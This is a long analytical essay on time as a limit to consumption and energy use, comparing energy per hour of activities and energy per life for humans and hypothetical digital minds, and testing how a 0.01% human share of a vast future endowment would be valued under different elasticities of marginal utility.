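Time-use surveys, in which people record what they do during a day, only partly support Linder's picture of hurried leisure. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2007) found that Americans gained several hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003. In the American Time Use Survey, people average about five hours of leisure a day and spend roughly half of it watching television, so most are evidently not trying to fit as many goods as possible into each hour. But an average can hide a shortage of time among working parents, and in *Pressed for Time*, Wajcman recommends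 studying how time is distributed between people instead of how fast life has become.

### Satiation with money

*Consumption Takes Time* (Steedman, 2001) starts from the fact that everyone has 168 hours a week. Unlike money, an hour can't be saved for later. Someone who spends more time on one activity has to spend less time on another, even if they can afford everything. A person could therefore have no use for more money and still enjoy every concert they attend, because going to another would take time from something they like more.

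Suppose someone has 40 free hours a month and would most like to spend 20 of them at concerts, which cost $50 an hour, and 20 reading library books, which are free. With $500 to spend, they can afford only 10 hours of concerts and read for the other 30. With $1,000, they can divide their time exactly as they wish. With $2,000, they do the same and have $1,000 left over. In *The Relative Importance of Time and Money for Consumer Behavior and Prosperity*, Fellner and Seidl (2012) call these situations relative money scarcity, relative satiation and relative time scarcity. In the last, only time limits what the person can do, so more income wouldn't necessarily make them better off.

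Time limits consumption much less if people can keep paying for better ways to spend the same hour. The spare $1,000 could buy better seats, and a private performance, new goods or positional goods could use up much more. Fellner and Seidl's *Satiated Consumers* includes product quality in its model and examines the preconditions for satiation.

### Energy per hour of activity

The same distinction applies to energy:

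energy use = sum of (hours spent on each activity × energy per hour)

In *A time use perspective on the materials intensity of consumption* (2002), Mikko Jalas combined Finnish data on how households spend their time with estimates of the energy their purchases require, so that he could compare activities by energy use per hour. In *Time, gender and carbon* (2012), Druckman and colleagues made a similar comparison of greenhouse gas emissions for the time British adults spend outside paid work. They found that leisure generally causes lower emissions per hour than activities such as household chores.

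This suggests that people could work less, enjoy more leisure and use less energy. But the result is an average over what people currently do in their free time. Someone who gets Fridays off and spends them flying to other cities will use more energy than before, unless the loss of pay means they can't afford the flights.

#### Faster travel, longer distances

Travel is a good example because the time people spend on it has changed so little. *Toward Green Mobility* credits Zahavi, who studied travel for the World Bank in the 1970s and early 1980s, with finding that people at every level of economic development travel for about an hour a day. Schafer and Victor (2000), in *The future mobility of the world population*, put the average at 1.1 hours. They also found that people spend a predictable share of their income on travel. Richer people can therefore pay to go further, but they need faster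 vehicles to do so in the same time.

Someone who walks for 1.1 hours at 5 km an hour covers 5.5 km. In a car averaging 40 km an hour, they could cover that distance in about eight minutes and save nearly an hour, or travel for the full 1.1 hours and cover 44 km. Over several decades, people use the extra speed to live further from work and shop further from home.

Hunter-Batal and colleagues (2025) studied travel in 43 countries with more than half of the world's people. The average travel time was 1.3 hours a day, plus or minus 0.2, according to AlphaGalileo's *Humanity travels an average of 78 minutes per day*. Over fifty years, the world's total income grew 7.4-fold and passenger travel grew nearly in proportion, according to *Long-Term Trends in Global Passenger Mobility*. Hunter-Batal and colleagues note that distance has grown much faster than energy efficiency per kilometre has improved.

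Daily travel time is only approximately constant. A European table, *Short distance passenger*, gives 13 minutes a day for Latvia, 41 for Denmark, 79 for Germany and 89 for Switzerland. The surveys aren't fully comparable, which may explain the Latvian figure, but the gap between Denmark and Germany is still large. Schafer (2000) compared about 30 surveys in *Regularities in travel demand* and called the stability "rather rough".

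Still, travel time varies much less than distance. Hunter-Batal and colleagues found that people travel less than 10 km a day on average in some countries and more than 150 km in others. This is strong evidence that a limit on travel time doesn't limit distance or energy, but weaker evidence that faster vehicles caused all the extra travel, since higher incomes paid for both the vehicles and the trips.

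#### From reading to private flight

The table below compares an hour of five activities under the following assumptions. A reading lamp uses 10 watts, and a television and its share of the internet use 120 watts. The driver travels alone at 80 km an hour in a car that uses 6 litres of petrol per 100 km. The airliner flies at 800 km an hour and burns 3 litres of fuel per passenger for every 100 km. The large private jet burns 1,500 litres an hour and carries one passenger. A litre of petrol contains about 33 megajoules (MJ) and a litre of jet fuel about 35 MJ. A megajoule is a thousandth of a gigajoule.

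| Activity | Energy per hour (MJ) | Energy if it filled 16 hours a day (GJ a year) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reading | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Watching video | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Driving | 160 | 930 |
| Flying on an airliner | 840 | 4,900 |
| Flying on a private jet | 52,500 | 310,000 |

The private jet uses about 1.5 million times as much energy per hour as the reading lamp. In about 17 minutes it uses 15.3 GJ, the energy one person needs for a year of decent living in Millward-Hopkins's model. If four people share the flight, each of them uses that amount in about 70 minutes. Even a light jet that burns 600 litres of fuel an hour uses 21 GJ per hour.

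These figures leave out the energy used to make books, televisions and vehicles, an omission that matters most for reading. If a paperback takes 10 MJ to make and one person reads it in ten hours, that adds 1 MJ per hour, but driving still uses about 160 times as much energy per hour as reading.

Limited hours put a ceiling on energy use for any given set of activities, but that ceiling can be very high because time doesn't limit how much energy each activity takes. Someone who spent every waking hour on the jet would use about 20,000 times as much energy as a decent life requires, and a larger aircraft would raise the ceiling further.

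If everyone spent 1.3 hours a day driving alone at 160 MJ an hour, each person would burn about 76 GJ of fuel a year, nearly as much energy as the average person now uses for all purposes. *People worldwide spend nearly the same amount of time on daily travel* similarly warns that world energy consumption could double if people widely depended on petrol cars carrying few passengers. Self-driving cars might also lead people to accept longer journeys, because they could work or read on the way. If travel time rose to 1.6 hours a day, the same cars would use 23% more fuel.

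### Consumption that takes no attention

People can also consume without spending time on it. A large house needs heating and cooling while its owner sleeps or is away. Millward-Hopkins's model allows about 0.1 GJ a year for each square metre of very efficient housing, including construction. At that rate, a couple with 3,000 square metres would use 150 GJ each, almost ten times their decent living energy, even if they spent most of their time in two rooms. A holiday home or a yacht kept ready for use also takes energy while nobody is there. Steedman treats availability without consumption as a separate topic, and people may well value being able to go somewhere they rarely visit.

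One person's hour of consumption can also take many hours of other people's work. Six cooks might spend a day preparing a dinner that the host eats in an hour, and a private concert can occupy sixty musicians. Not everyone can live like this, because the average person can't receive more hours of service than the average person provides. Machines could loosen that limit, but they would use some energy.

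Time does not limit the size of gifts and bequests, since writing a cheque for $1 billion takes no longer than writing one for $100. But most of the money then pays for someone else's food, housing or medicine. Including the energy used to provide these in both the donor's needs and the recipients' would count it twice.

### How far attention limits enjoyment

A person who lives to 80 and sleeps eight hours a night is awake for about 470,000 hours. On a hedonist view, their lifetime wellbeing depends on those hours and how good each one feels. Money seems to do little to make an hour feel better, since happiness differed only slightly between low and high incomes in Killingsworth's data. An hour on a private jet takes over 300 times as much energy as an hour of driving, but it is presumably not 300 times as pleasant. The jet may be worth more to its owner because it saves time, but they still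 have to spend that time on something.

Limited time is a good reason to think that a hedonist's gains from consumption run out long before their ability to spend does. It doesn't establish a maximum, because nobody knows how good an hour could be. A better treatment for depression could improve thousands of hours while using very little energy.

Attention matters less on a desire theory that counts desires about things people never experience. A parent may want their grandchildren to do well after the parent dies, and a donor may want a forest they will never see to survive. On this view, spending can improve someone's life without taking up any of their time. On an objective list theory, how much attention matters depends on the item. Friendship takes many hours that money can't replace, while a scientist who can pay for assistants may achieve more in the same number of hours.

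Longer lives would relax the limit on total hours. Steedman allows for people changing how much time they have, and Hall and Jones give a reason why rich people would pay for longer lives. Each extra year adds about 5,800 waking hours, which can be as good as earlier ones if the person stays healthy. At the energy use required for decent living, doubling a lifespan from 80 to 160 years would raise lifetime energy use from about 1,200 to 2,400 GJ. The yearly requirement per person would stay the same, apart from the energy for extra medical care, but the population would eventually double if the number of births stayed the same.

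Longer lives would not add hours to the day. In Becker's model, an hour costs a person the pay they could have earned in it, so someone who lived fifty years longer at the same hourly pay would have just as much reason to hurry through dinner. Only a mind that ran faster than a human one could fit more hours of experience into each day.

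## Energy per life: humans and digital minds compared

A mind faster than a human one would most likely have to run on a computer. If such a digital mind could have welfare, a good life for it might require a very different amount of energy than a good human life does. Shulman and Bostrom (*Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, 2020) argue that people could eventually build digital minds that get far more wellbeing than humans do from the same resources. They call such a being a super-beneficiary. The idea comes from Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains more from any sacrifice than others lose by making it.

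### Four routes to more welfare per joule

A simple formula helps to show where an advantage could come from:

welfare per joule = (welfare per subjective year × subjective years) ÷ energy

A subjective year is a year as the mind experiences it, which for a human is the same as a calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine routes to superhuman welfare, four of which directly affect this formula: a lower cost of living, faster thinking, freedom from boredom, and a different size of mind.

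Living more cheaply would reduce the energy a digital mind needs. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware for a digital mind to cost much less than supporting a human body, and a virtual house to cost less than a real one. A digital mind also wouldn't fall ill or need protection from the weather. If the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, as they ask readers to suppose, each digital mind would use 1/120 as much energy as the human.

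A digital mind that thinks faster lives more subjective years per calendar year. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human minds. But they accept that doubling a mind's speed takes nearly twice as much hardware. If power rises in proportion to hardware, a mind that runs 1,000 times faster uses about 1,000 times as much power, and its welfare per joule stays the same. Near the limits of the technology, power rises faster than speed, so welfare per joule falls. Speed does let one individual fit more life into a calendar year than any human can, which matters to people who think benefiting existing minds is more important than creating new ones.

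A digital mind that never got bored or built up a tolerance to pleasure would have more welfare in each subjective year. People enjoy food less once they are full, and most pleasures fade with repetition. Shulman and Bostrom attribute this to evolution, which favoured pleasures that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they made life pleasant overall. An engineer could design a digital mind without these limits. If a person feels wonderful for one hour a day and a digital mind could feel that way for all 24, the digital mind would have 24 times as many wonderful hours. This argument is strong for a hedonist but weaker on an objective list theory, because boredom also drives people to learn things and meet each other, and a mind that never tired of one pleasure might do neither.

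The effect of mind size depends on how quickly welfare grows with computation. Suppose a mind's welfare is proportional to its size raised to the power k, and someone can build either one large mind or 1,000 minds, each a thousandth of its size.

| k | Welfare of the large mind | Total welfare of the 1,000 small minds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.03 |

Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient. Even at human size, a mind could probably do without some of what the brain does. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, for example, but blind people are no less aware than anyone else. But nobody knows the value of k. If it is low, insects may already have far more capacity for welfare than humanity does, which many people will find hard to accept.

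### The human side

Four figures could all claim to be the power that a human life takes:

| What it covers | Power | GJ a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brain | 20 W | 0.6 |
| Whole body | 100 W | 3.2 |
| Decent living (final energy) | 485 W | 15.3 |
| Average American (primary energy) | 9,000 W | 284 |

The brain's 20 watts are the closest match to the power a computer uses to think, but a brain can't live without a body. The 485 watts from Millward-Hopkins's model for 2050 are the best match to what it takes to support one more person in reasonable comfort. Adding the energy in food brings the total to about 585 watts. The American figure is what people in a rich country use now, whether or not they need it.

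### The digital side

Researchers usually measure a computer's speed in floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point) per second. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the most thorough estimate of the speed needed to match a brain. His preferred method estimates how many operations would model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do the same tasks. He found answers from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. He also used the brain's energy budget and a physical limit on how little energy computing can use to estimate an upper bound, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10%.

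Numbers of this size come from multiplying the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by the average firing rate. *More than MACs* (2025) estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 times a second, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 signals a second. If each signal counts as one operation, the total is a little below Carlsmith's central figure.

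Later estimates haven't narrowed the range. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16 and reports values from 10^15 to 10^17 in the literature. The estimate depends on whether researchers count only signals between neurons or also the processing in each neuron's branches and the brain's slower chemical changes. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026) repeats a figure of 10^18 but warns against comparing brains and chips by operations per watt, because brains work by noisy chemical processes rather than discrete arithmetic.

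To turn operations into energy, we need the efficiency of chips. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives figures for Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, and a rough value for 2026 follows in four steps:

1. The B200 performs at most 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision and draws 1,000 watts, so it manages 4.5 × 10^12 operations per joule.
2. Efficiency is improving by about 40% a year, which suggests 6.3 × 10^12 for a 2026 chip.
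3. If programs keep the chip busy half the time, the figure falls to about 3.2 × 10^12.
4. If cooling, the rest of the server and manufacture add 50% to the energy, it falls to about 2 × 10^12.

The last two steps are guesses, but they matter much less than the uncertainty about the brain. Running a B200 for five years takes 158 GJ, so manufacture would be a small part of the total unless it took tens of gigajoules per chip. The power a digital mind needs is then:

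power in watts = operations per second ÷ (2 × 10^12)

| Operations per second | Source of the figure | Power | GJ a year | Subjective time on 15.3 GJ |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10^13 | Carlsmith's low end | 5 W | 0.16 | 97 years |
| 10^14 | Shiller, for the parts of the brain that matter most to having a mind | 50 W | 1.6 | 10 years |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith's central figure | 500 W | 16 | 1 year |
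| 10^16 | *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 5 kW | 160 | 5 weeks |
| 10^17 | Carlsmith's high end | 50 kW | 1,600 | 3.5 days |
| 10^18 | *Embodied Neurocomputation* | 500 kW | 16,000 | 8 hours |

Within Carlsmith's range alone, a digital mind could use a quarter as much power as a human brain or more than five times as much as an average American. By coincidence, his central figure gives almost exactly the power needed for a decent human life. A digital mind would have to run on about 4 watts, slightly below the table's lowest row, for Shulman and Bostrom's ratio of 120 to hold against a decent human life. The table counts electricity rather than primary energy, which would be 2.5 times as high if a coal plant supplied the electricity.

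But Shulman and Bostrom's claim is about mature technology. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, the energy per operation would halve about every two years and fall to a hundredth in 14, so a mind that takes 500 watts in 2026 would take 5 watts in 2040. The brain shows that much better efficiency is physically possible. *More than MACs* estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule, and most of the 170 AI accelerators in its comparison fell below the lower figure.

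#### Brain emulations and language models

Carlsmith's figures are for matching what the brain can do, but a system could perform every human task without feeling anything. If experience depends on the brain's internal processes, a digital mind might have to be an emulation, a program that reproduces those processes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2008 estimate that emulation could take from 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, depending on the level of detail. On 2026 hardware, one emulation at the top of that range would use about 25,000 times as much energy as the whole world does now.

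Moving data between chips may be a bigger obstacle than the speed of the chips themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues report that chips have become about three times faster every two years, while the connections between them have improved only 1.4-fold, so chips in a large brain simulation may sit idle much of the time until data arrives. One recent project used 14,000 graphics chips for a simplified model on the scale of a human brain. Programs that update a neuron or synapse only when a signal arrives, instead of every 0.1 milliseconds, could cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more.

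The first digital minds might not resemble brains. Shiller suggests using a language model as the unit and counting 100 tokens (pieces of words) as one second of mental life. A small model, Llama-2 7B, would then need 1.4 × 10^12 operations a second, which takes under 1 watt. For the much larger Llama-3 405B, Shiller gives 8 × 10^14, but his formula of two operations per parameter per token gives 8 × 10^13, or about 40 watts. Both models would use much less power than a human body. However, the choice of 100 tokens is arbitrary, and Shiller doesn't think current language models have much of a mind.

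Creating a digital mind also takes energy. If training took 5 × 10^26 operations, it would use 250,000 GJ on the same hardware. That is a very large amount for a single mind, but divided among a million copies it is 0.25 GJ each. The energy needed to raise a human can't be shared this way, since every child needs 275 GJ for 18 years of decent living.

### Average and marginal welfare

So far the comparison has used average welfare, which is a mind's total welfare divided by the energy it uses. Deciding where the next gigajoule should go requires knowing marginal welfare, which is how much welfare that gigajoule would add. For a human, the two can differ greatly.

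The table gives points of human wellbeing per gigajoule on the two invented curves used earlier, the logarithmic one and the one with an upper limit of 9 points.

| Energy use (GJ a year) | Average, logarithmic | Marginal, logarithmic | Average, with limit | Marginal, with limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15.3 | 0.30 | 0.094 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 80 | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| 200 | 0.042 | 0.0072 | 0.043 | 0.0020 |
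| 284 | 0.031 | 0.0051 | 0.031 | 0.0010 |

The first 15.3 GJ yield an average of 0.30 to 0.36 points per GJ. The 200th GJ yields 0.002 to 0.007 points, 40 to 170 times less.

If a digital mind has 8 points of wellbeing a year and runs at 10^15 operations a second, it gets about 0.5 points per gigajoule. That is somewhat more than a human living decently gets, and at least 100 times what an average American gets from the last gigajoule. At 10^17 operations a second, the digital mind gets only 0.005 points per gigajoule, far less than a human gets per gigajoule from the first 15 GJ. That is still as much as the American's last gigajoule adds on the logarithmic curve, and five times what it adds on the curve with a limit.

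On these numbers, digital minds could have a good claim to the energy that rich people barely benefit from, but not to the energy that keeps people fed and warm. If a digital mind needed only 10^13 operations a second, however, it would get about 50 points per gigajoule, over 100 times what a person gets per gigajoule from their first 15 GJ. Saturation therefore protects the human claim to a basic share only if digital minds need a fairly large amount of energy, or if people have some right to that share whatever else the energy could do.

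Comparing the digital mind with a rich American also favors the digital mind, because a poor person would gain more from an extra gigajoule than the American would. On the two curves, an extra gigajoule adds 0.3 to 0.4 points for someone who uses only 5 GJ a year, which is close to what the digital mind gains at 10^15 operations. Digital minds do have one advantage here, because poor people's need for more energy should eventually be met, while people could keep building new minds that each benefit as much as the last.

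### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that no computer system is known to have welfare. Shiller calls digital minds "largely hypothetical" for now. If a system had a 1% chance of having welfare, its expected welfare per joule would be a hundredth of the figures above, and the mind that runs at 10^15 operations would produce no more expected welfare per joule than an American's last gigajoule does on the logarithmic curve. Shulman and Bostrom can reply that they are describing what will become possible, and that today's ignorance is a reason to wait for evidence before handing over any resources. But the welfare could also turn out to be negative, in which case digital minds would produce suffering with little energy.

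Energy per life also depends on how copies are counted. Much of the case for digital minds depends on how easily people could copy them, but Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that an exact copy might be the same person running twice instead of a new one. If 1,000 identical copies having identical experiences count as one life, that life takes 1,000 times as much energy as a single copy. This would be easy to avoid in practice, because copies that hold different conversations soon have different experiences. It is harder to say how many minds there are when one model on one cluster of chips talks to a hundred people at once. Shiller counts a hundred virtual friends, but counting one mind would make the energy per mind a hundred times higher.

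A third difficulty is that these calculations measure wellbeing in points on a scale that humans and digital minds are assumed to share. In standard decision theory, a utility function describes what an agent would choose, and multiplying all its values by a thousand changes none of those choices. So preferences alone can't show that a digital mind wants something a thousand times as much as a person does. Shulman and Bostrom discuss methods that give every agent's preferences equal weight, but point out that a digital thermostat might then count as much as a person.

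How hard it is to compare a digital mind's wellbeing with a human's depends on the kind of mind. If an emulation worked just like a particular human brain, we could reasonably put its pleasures on the human scale. For a mind with no boredom, no body and no evolutionary history, "8 points a year" may have no clear meaning. Economists struggle to show that even two people mean the same thing by an 8.

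Finally, better buildings, vehicles and medical treatments could also improve the human side of the comparison. Shulman and Bostrom agree that technology could make human lives much happier, but think redesigning a living brain would be harder than designing a new mind, and riskier, since a drastic change might leave someone no longer the same person. Humans would also still need around 200 watts each for food, including the energy to produce and cook it, even if nothing else used energy. If chips keep improving at the current rate, the 500-watt mind would need less than that in about three years.

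A digital mind's energy use could also rise, however, because the 500 watts cover only its thinking. Digital minds might want detailed virtual surroundings, more memory or higher status than other digital minds, and satisfying those wants could take a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom would answer that designers can choose what the minds want, but this works only if designers have that much control and no reason to prefer ambitious minds.

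### What experts expect

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including philosophers, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with at least roughly the welfare capacity of a typical human. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will create one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050.

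For most later questions, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median forecast was that digital minds' combined welfare capacity would match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one, and that of a trillion humans within ten. A few respondents expected much slower growth, so the mean time to reach a trillion was about 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never". Respondents leaned slightly towards expecting the minds to be happy, but 20% expected more bad than good.

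Respondents were much more doubtful about super-beneficiaries. They were asked what share of digital welfare after ten years would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%. Some thought such minds would be too hard to build so soon, or that companies would have no reason to build them when many small systems would be more useful. Others expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power, or doubted that "1,000 times" means anything when applied to experience. Those who gave higher figures argued that welfare has no obvious upper limit, and that even a few such minds could account for most of the total.

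These doubts are weaker evidence against Shulman and Bostrom than they seem, because Caviola and Saad asked about a different property. Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiary is efficient, while the one in the survey has an enormous capacity for welfare, however much energy it uses. A mind with ordinary human feelings that ran on 1 watt would be very efficient but wouldn't qualify as a super-beneficiary in the survey. A mind that ran 2,000 times faster than a human could qualify, even if it used as much energy per subjective year as a human does.

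The forecast of a trillion is harder to reconcile with the energy figures. One response to the survey pointed out that a trillion minds at 10^15 operations a second would need 10^27 in total. On 2026 hardware, that would take 500 terawatts, about 25 times the world's present energy use. If the energy efficiency of chips kept improving by 40% a year until 2050, it would take less than 1% of present use. If the improvement stopped after ten years, it would take about 85%. Chip supply is another constraint. In Shiller's moderate scenario, all the world's AI chips together could perform about 3 × 10^25 operations a second in 2050, enough for some 30 billion such minds if the chips ran nothing else. Even in his most optimistic scenario, a trillion minds would take up a third of the total capacity of 3 × 10^27.

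Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, since they found many participants through research groups on the subject. This could have raised the forecasts of how soon digital minds will arrive and how fast they will multiply. It also makes the participants' scepticism about super-beneficiaries more striking, because they were already inclined to take digital minds seriously.

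## How much a small share of a vast endowment would be worth

Even if digital minds could turn energy into wellbeing far better than people can, people might not have to give up much for them. If resources became a trillion times as plentiful as today, a ten-thousandth share would still be a hundred million times what humanity has now. Whether people should be content with that share depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls.

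### The elasticity of marginal utility

Economists usually describe that fall with one number, the elasticity of marginal utility, written η (the Greek letter eta). If η is 1.5, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of the next unit by about 1.5%. If η is the same at every level of consumption c, utility u (the economists' word for the wellbeing a person gets) follows this formula:

u = (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

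When η is exactly 1, the formula becomes the natural logarithm of c. The table gives c in multiples of today's consumption, so today's utility is zero.

| Consumption (times today's) | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.26 | η = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 18 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,998 | 13.8 | 3.7 | 0.999999 |
| Upper limit | none | none | 3.8 | 1 |

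If η is below 1, each doubling of consumption adds more utility than the one before, even though each extra dollar adds less. If η is 1, every doubling adds the same amount. If η is above 1, each doubling adds less, and utility can never exceed 1 ÷ (η − 1). With an η of 2, becoming ten times richer gives someone 90% of the utility they could gain from any increase in wealth, however large.

### Estimates of η

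In *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2007), Layard, Mayraz and Nickell fitted this formula to people's reports of happiness and life satisfaction. They used six surveys, which together covered over 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. For each survey, they estimated the η that best explained how the answers rose with household income, holding constant age, education, marital status and whether people worked. The six estimates ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. If happy people's answers understate further improvements in their lives, this method overestimates η. They found some sign of that, but correcting for it lowered their estimate only to 1.24.

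Other economists infer η from what people and governments choose. Groom and Maddison (2018), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, used four such methods. One assumes that a government sets income tax so that every taxpayer gives up the same amount of utility, which implies:

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate)

For example, if someone pays 25% of their income in tax and 35% on their last pound, η is 1.5. This estimate is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, and governments also set taxes to win votes or to stop rich people from leaving. The other three methods look at how people shift spending over time when interest rates change, how their spending on particular goods responds to income and prices, and how much insurance they buy. Groom and Maddison's central estimate was also 1.5, and they could rule out 1, the value in the British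 government's official guidance.

The average of 1,711 British and American estimates of η, from 158 studies, is 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. Individual estimates vary much more than this interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the average. Layard and colleagues mention a study of game shows that found contestants nearly indifferent to risk, which implies an η near 0, and a study of insurance purchases that implied an η above 10.

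All these figures come from ordinary incomes. Layard and colleagues left out people whose incomes were unusually high or low for someone with their characteristics. Where a survey recorded only income bands, they gave everyone in the top band an income 1.5 times its lower limit, so their results can't show what happens among the very rich.

It is also hard to tell an η of 1 from an η of 1.26 over ordinary incomes. If η is 1.26, each doubling of income adds 84% as much wellbeing as the one before, and slightly uneven steps on the survey scale could hide that decline. Killingsworth found that mood rises equally steeply with log income above and below $80,000, which fits an η of 1. Stevenson and Wolfers found a steeper slope among rich countries, which suggests an η below 1. But after 43 doublings, a roughly ten-trillionfold increase, the next doubling would add as much as the first if η is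 1, and only 0.04% as much if η is 1.26.

η may also not be constant. Suppose someone who consumes $40,000 a year would give up $160,000 of consumption for one more year of life. With a constant η of 2, this would mean that life stops being worth living below $8,000 a year. Billions of people consume less than that, and nearly all of them want to go on living. With logarithmic utility, the cut-off is about $730, which is still uncomfortably high but much more believable. If a constant η of 2 gives such an implausible result at a fifth of this person's consumption, we shouldn't trust it at a billion times their consumption.

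### Ninety-nine point nine nine per cent

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a technologically advanced future:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

For a total utilitarian, who wants to maximize the sum of wellbeing, the 99.99% division is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom say that for ordinary humans it may be more than 90% as desirable as keeping everything, because total wealth would be so large. They base this on the expected size of future wealth, not on a utility function, but it is easy to test with the formula above.

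Suppose that total resources are 10^N times today's, that the number of people stays the same, and that they share equally. If humans keep everything, each person consumes 10^N times as much as now. If they keep 0.01%, each consumes 10^(N − 4) times as much. With logarithmic utility, the smaller share is worth this fraction of the larger one:

(N − 4) ÷ N

The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10^13, so capturing all of the Sun's output would make N about 13. Capturing the light of the whole Milky Way, which is tens of billions of times as much, would make N about 24. The table shows how much of the possible gain humans would get from 0.01% of the resources.

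| N | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.26 | η = 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.7% | 20% | 47% | 90% |
| 8 | 1% | 50% | 92% | 99.99% |
| 13 | 1% | 69% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 24 | 1% | 83% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 40 | 1% | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

For an endowment on the scale of the Sun, Shulman and Bostrom's 90% is too low if η is 1.26 or more, and too high if utility is logarithmic. An N of 40 would take about 10^27 Suns, far more than the estimated number of stars in the observable universe. Better technology could also raise N by getting more out of each joule, but a thousandfold improvement would add only 3 to N.

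Getting 69% of the possible gain would still mean an extraordinary life by present standards. At an N of 13, each person's share of the human 0.01% would be about 2.5 terawatts, an eighth of what the whole world uses today. Humans lose the other 31% because, on a logarithmic curve, going from a billion times today's consumption to ten trillion times adds as much as going from today's level to 10,000 times as much. Many people will find that hard to believe, which is a reason to doubt that the logarithm applies at such high levels of consumption.

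#### Counting the value of present lives

These percentages count only the gain over today, as if a present life were worth nothing. Let v be the value of a present life, measured in tenfold increases in consumption. The 0.01% share is then worth:

(v + N − 4) ÷ (v + N)

Someone who would give up four years' worth of consumption for one extra year of life has a v of 1.7, by the reasoning Hall and Jones used for health spending. The Gallup ladder gives a higher figure. Each tenfold increase in income goes with a rise of 0.92 points, so if any life rated above 0 is worth living, someone who rates theirs 6 has a v of about 6.5.

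| Value of a present life | v | Worth of the 0.01% share when N = 13 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not counted | 0 | 69% |
| One year is worth four years' consumption | 1.7 | 73% |
| 6 points on the ladder | 6.5 | 80% |
| Value needed to reach 90% | 27 | 90% |

(The ladder row assumes that wellbeing can keep rising past 10. It also assumes that 0, the worst possible life, is only just not worth living. If life is worth living only above 3, the result is 75%.)

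Counting present lives makes most sense if the alternative is losing them. Shulman and Bostrom recommend their division partly to avoid a contest in which one side might take everything. If humans have an even chance of getting everything or nothing, they get 50% of the best outcome in expectation, and super-beneficiaries get roughly the same. Under the 99.99% division, humans get 70 to 80% and super-beneficiaries get nearly everything they could use. Both sides should therefore prefer the division to the contest, even though the human figure falls short of 90%. If humans were certain to win the contest, they would have no selfish reason to agree.

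The share of 0.01% is also only an example. With a logarithmic value function and N = 13, a human share of 1% would be worth 85% as much as the whole endowment, and 5% would be worth 90%. A total utilitarian who agreed to give humans 1% instead of 0.01% would lose about 1% of the possible value, while humans would gain 15 percentage points.

### Aims that grow with resources

Some people want things they could never have enough of. *Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, gives several non-altruistic examples. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines with their own image. For such a person η is 0, and 0.01% of the resources is worth 0.01% as much as all of them.

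Few people seem to live this way now, but a very weak desire of this kind could come to dominate. Suppose a person's utility is:

u = ln c + c ÷ 1,000,000

At 100 times today's consumption, the logarithm contributes 4.6 and the second term contributes 0.0001, far too little for a survey to detect. At an N of 13, keeping everything gives this person about 10 million points, nearly all from the second term, while the 0.01% share gives about 1,021. Estimates of η from ordinary incomes therefore could not show that someone whose utility looks exactly logarithmic today would regard the compromise as almost worthless.

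Billionaires' giving provides a little evidence that most people don't have a strong altruistic aim that grows with resources. Forethought estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. If most people had such an aim, billionaires should already be giving away much more, since they have little left to gain from personal consumption. But some plan to give most of their money away when they die, and others may have aims that grow with resources but aren't charitable, such as controlling more companies. A billionaire with $5 billion also has an income only about ten thousand times the world average, while the 0.01% share at an N of 13 would give everyone a billion times as much as now.

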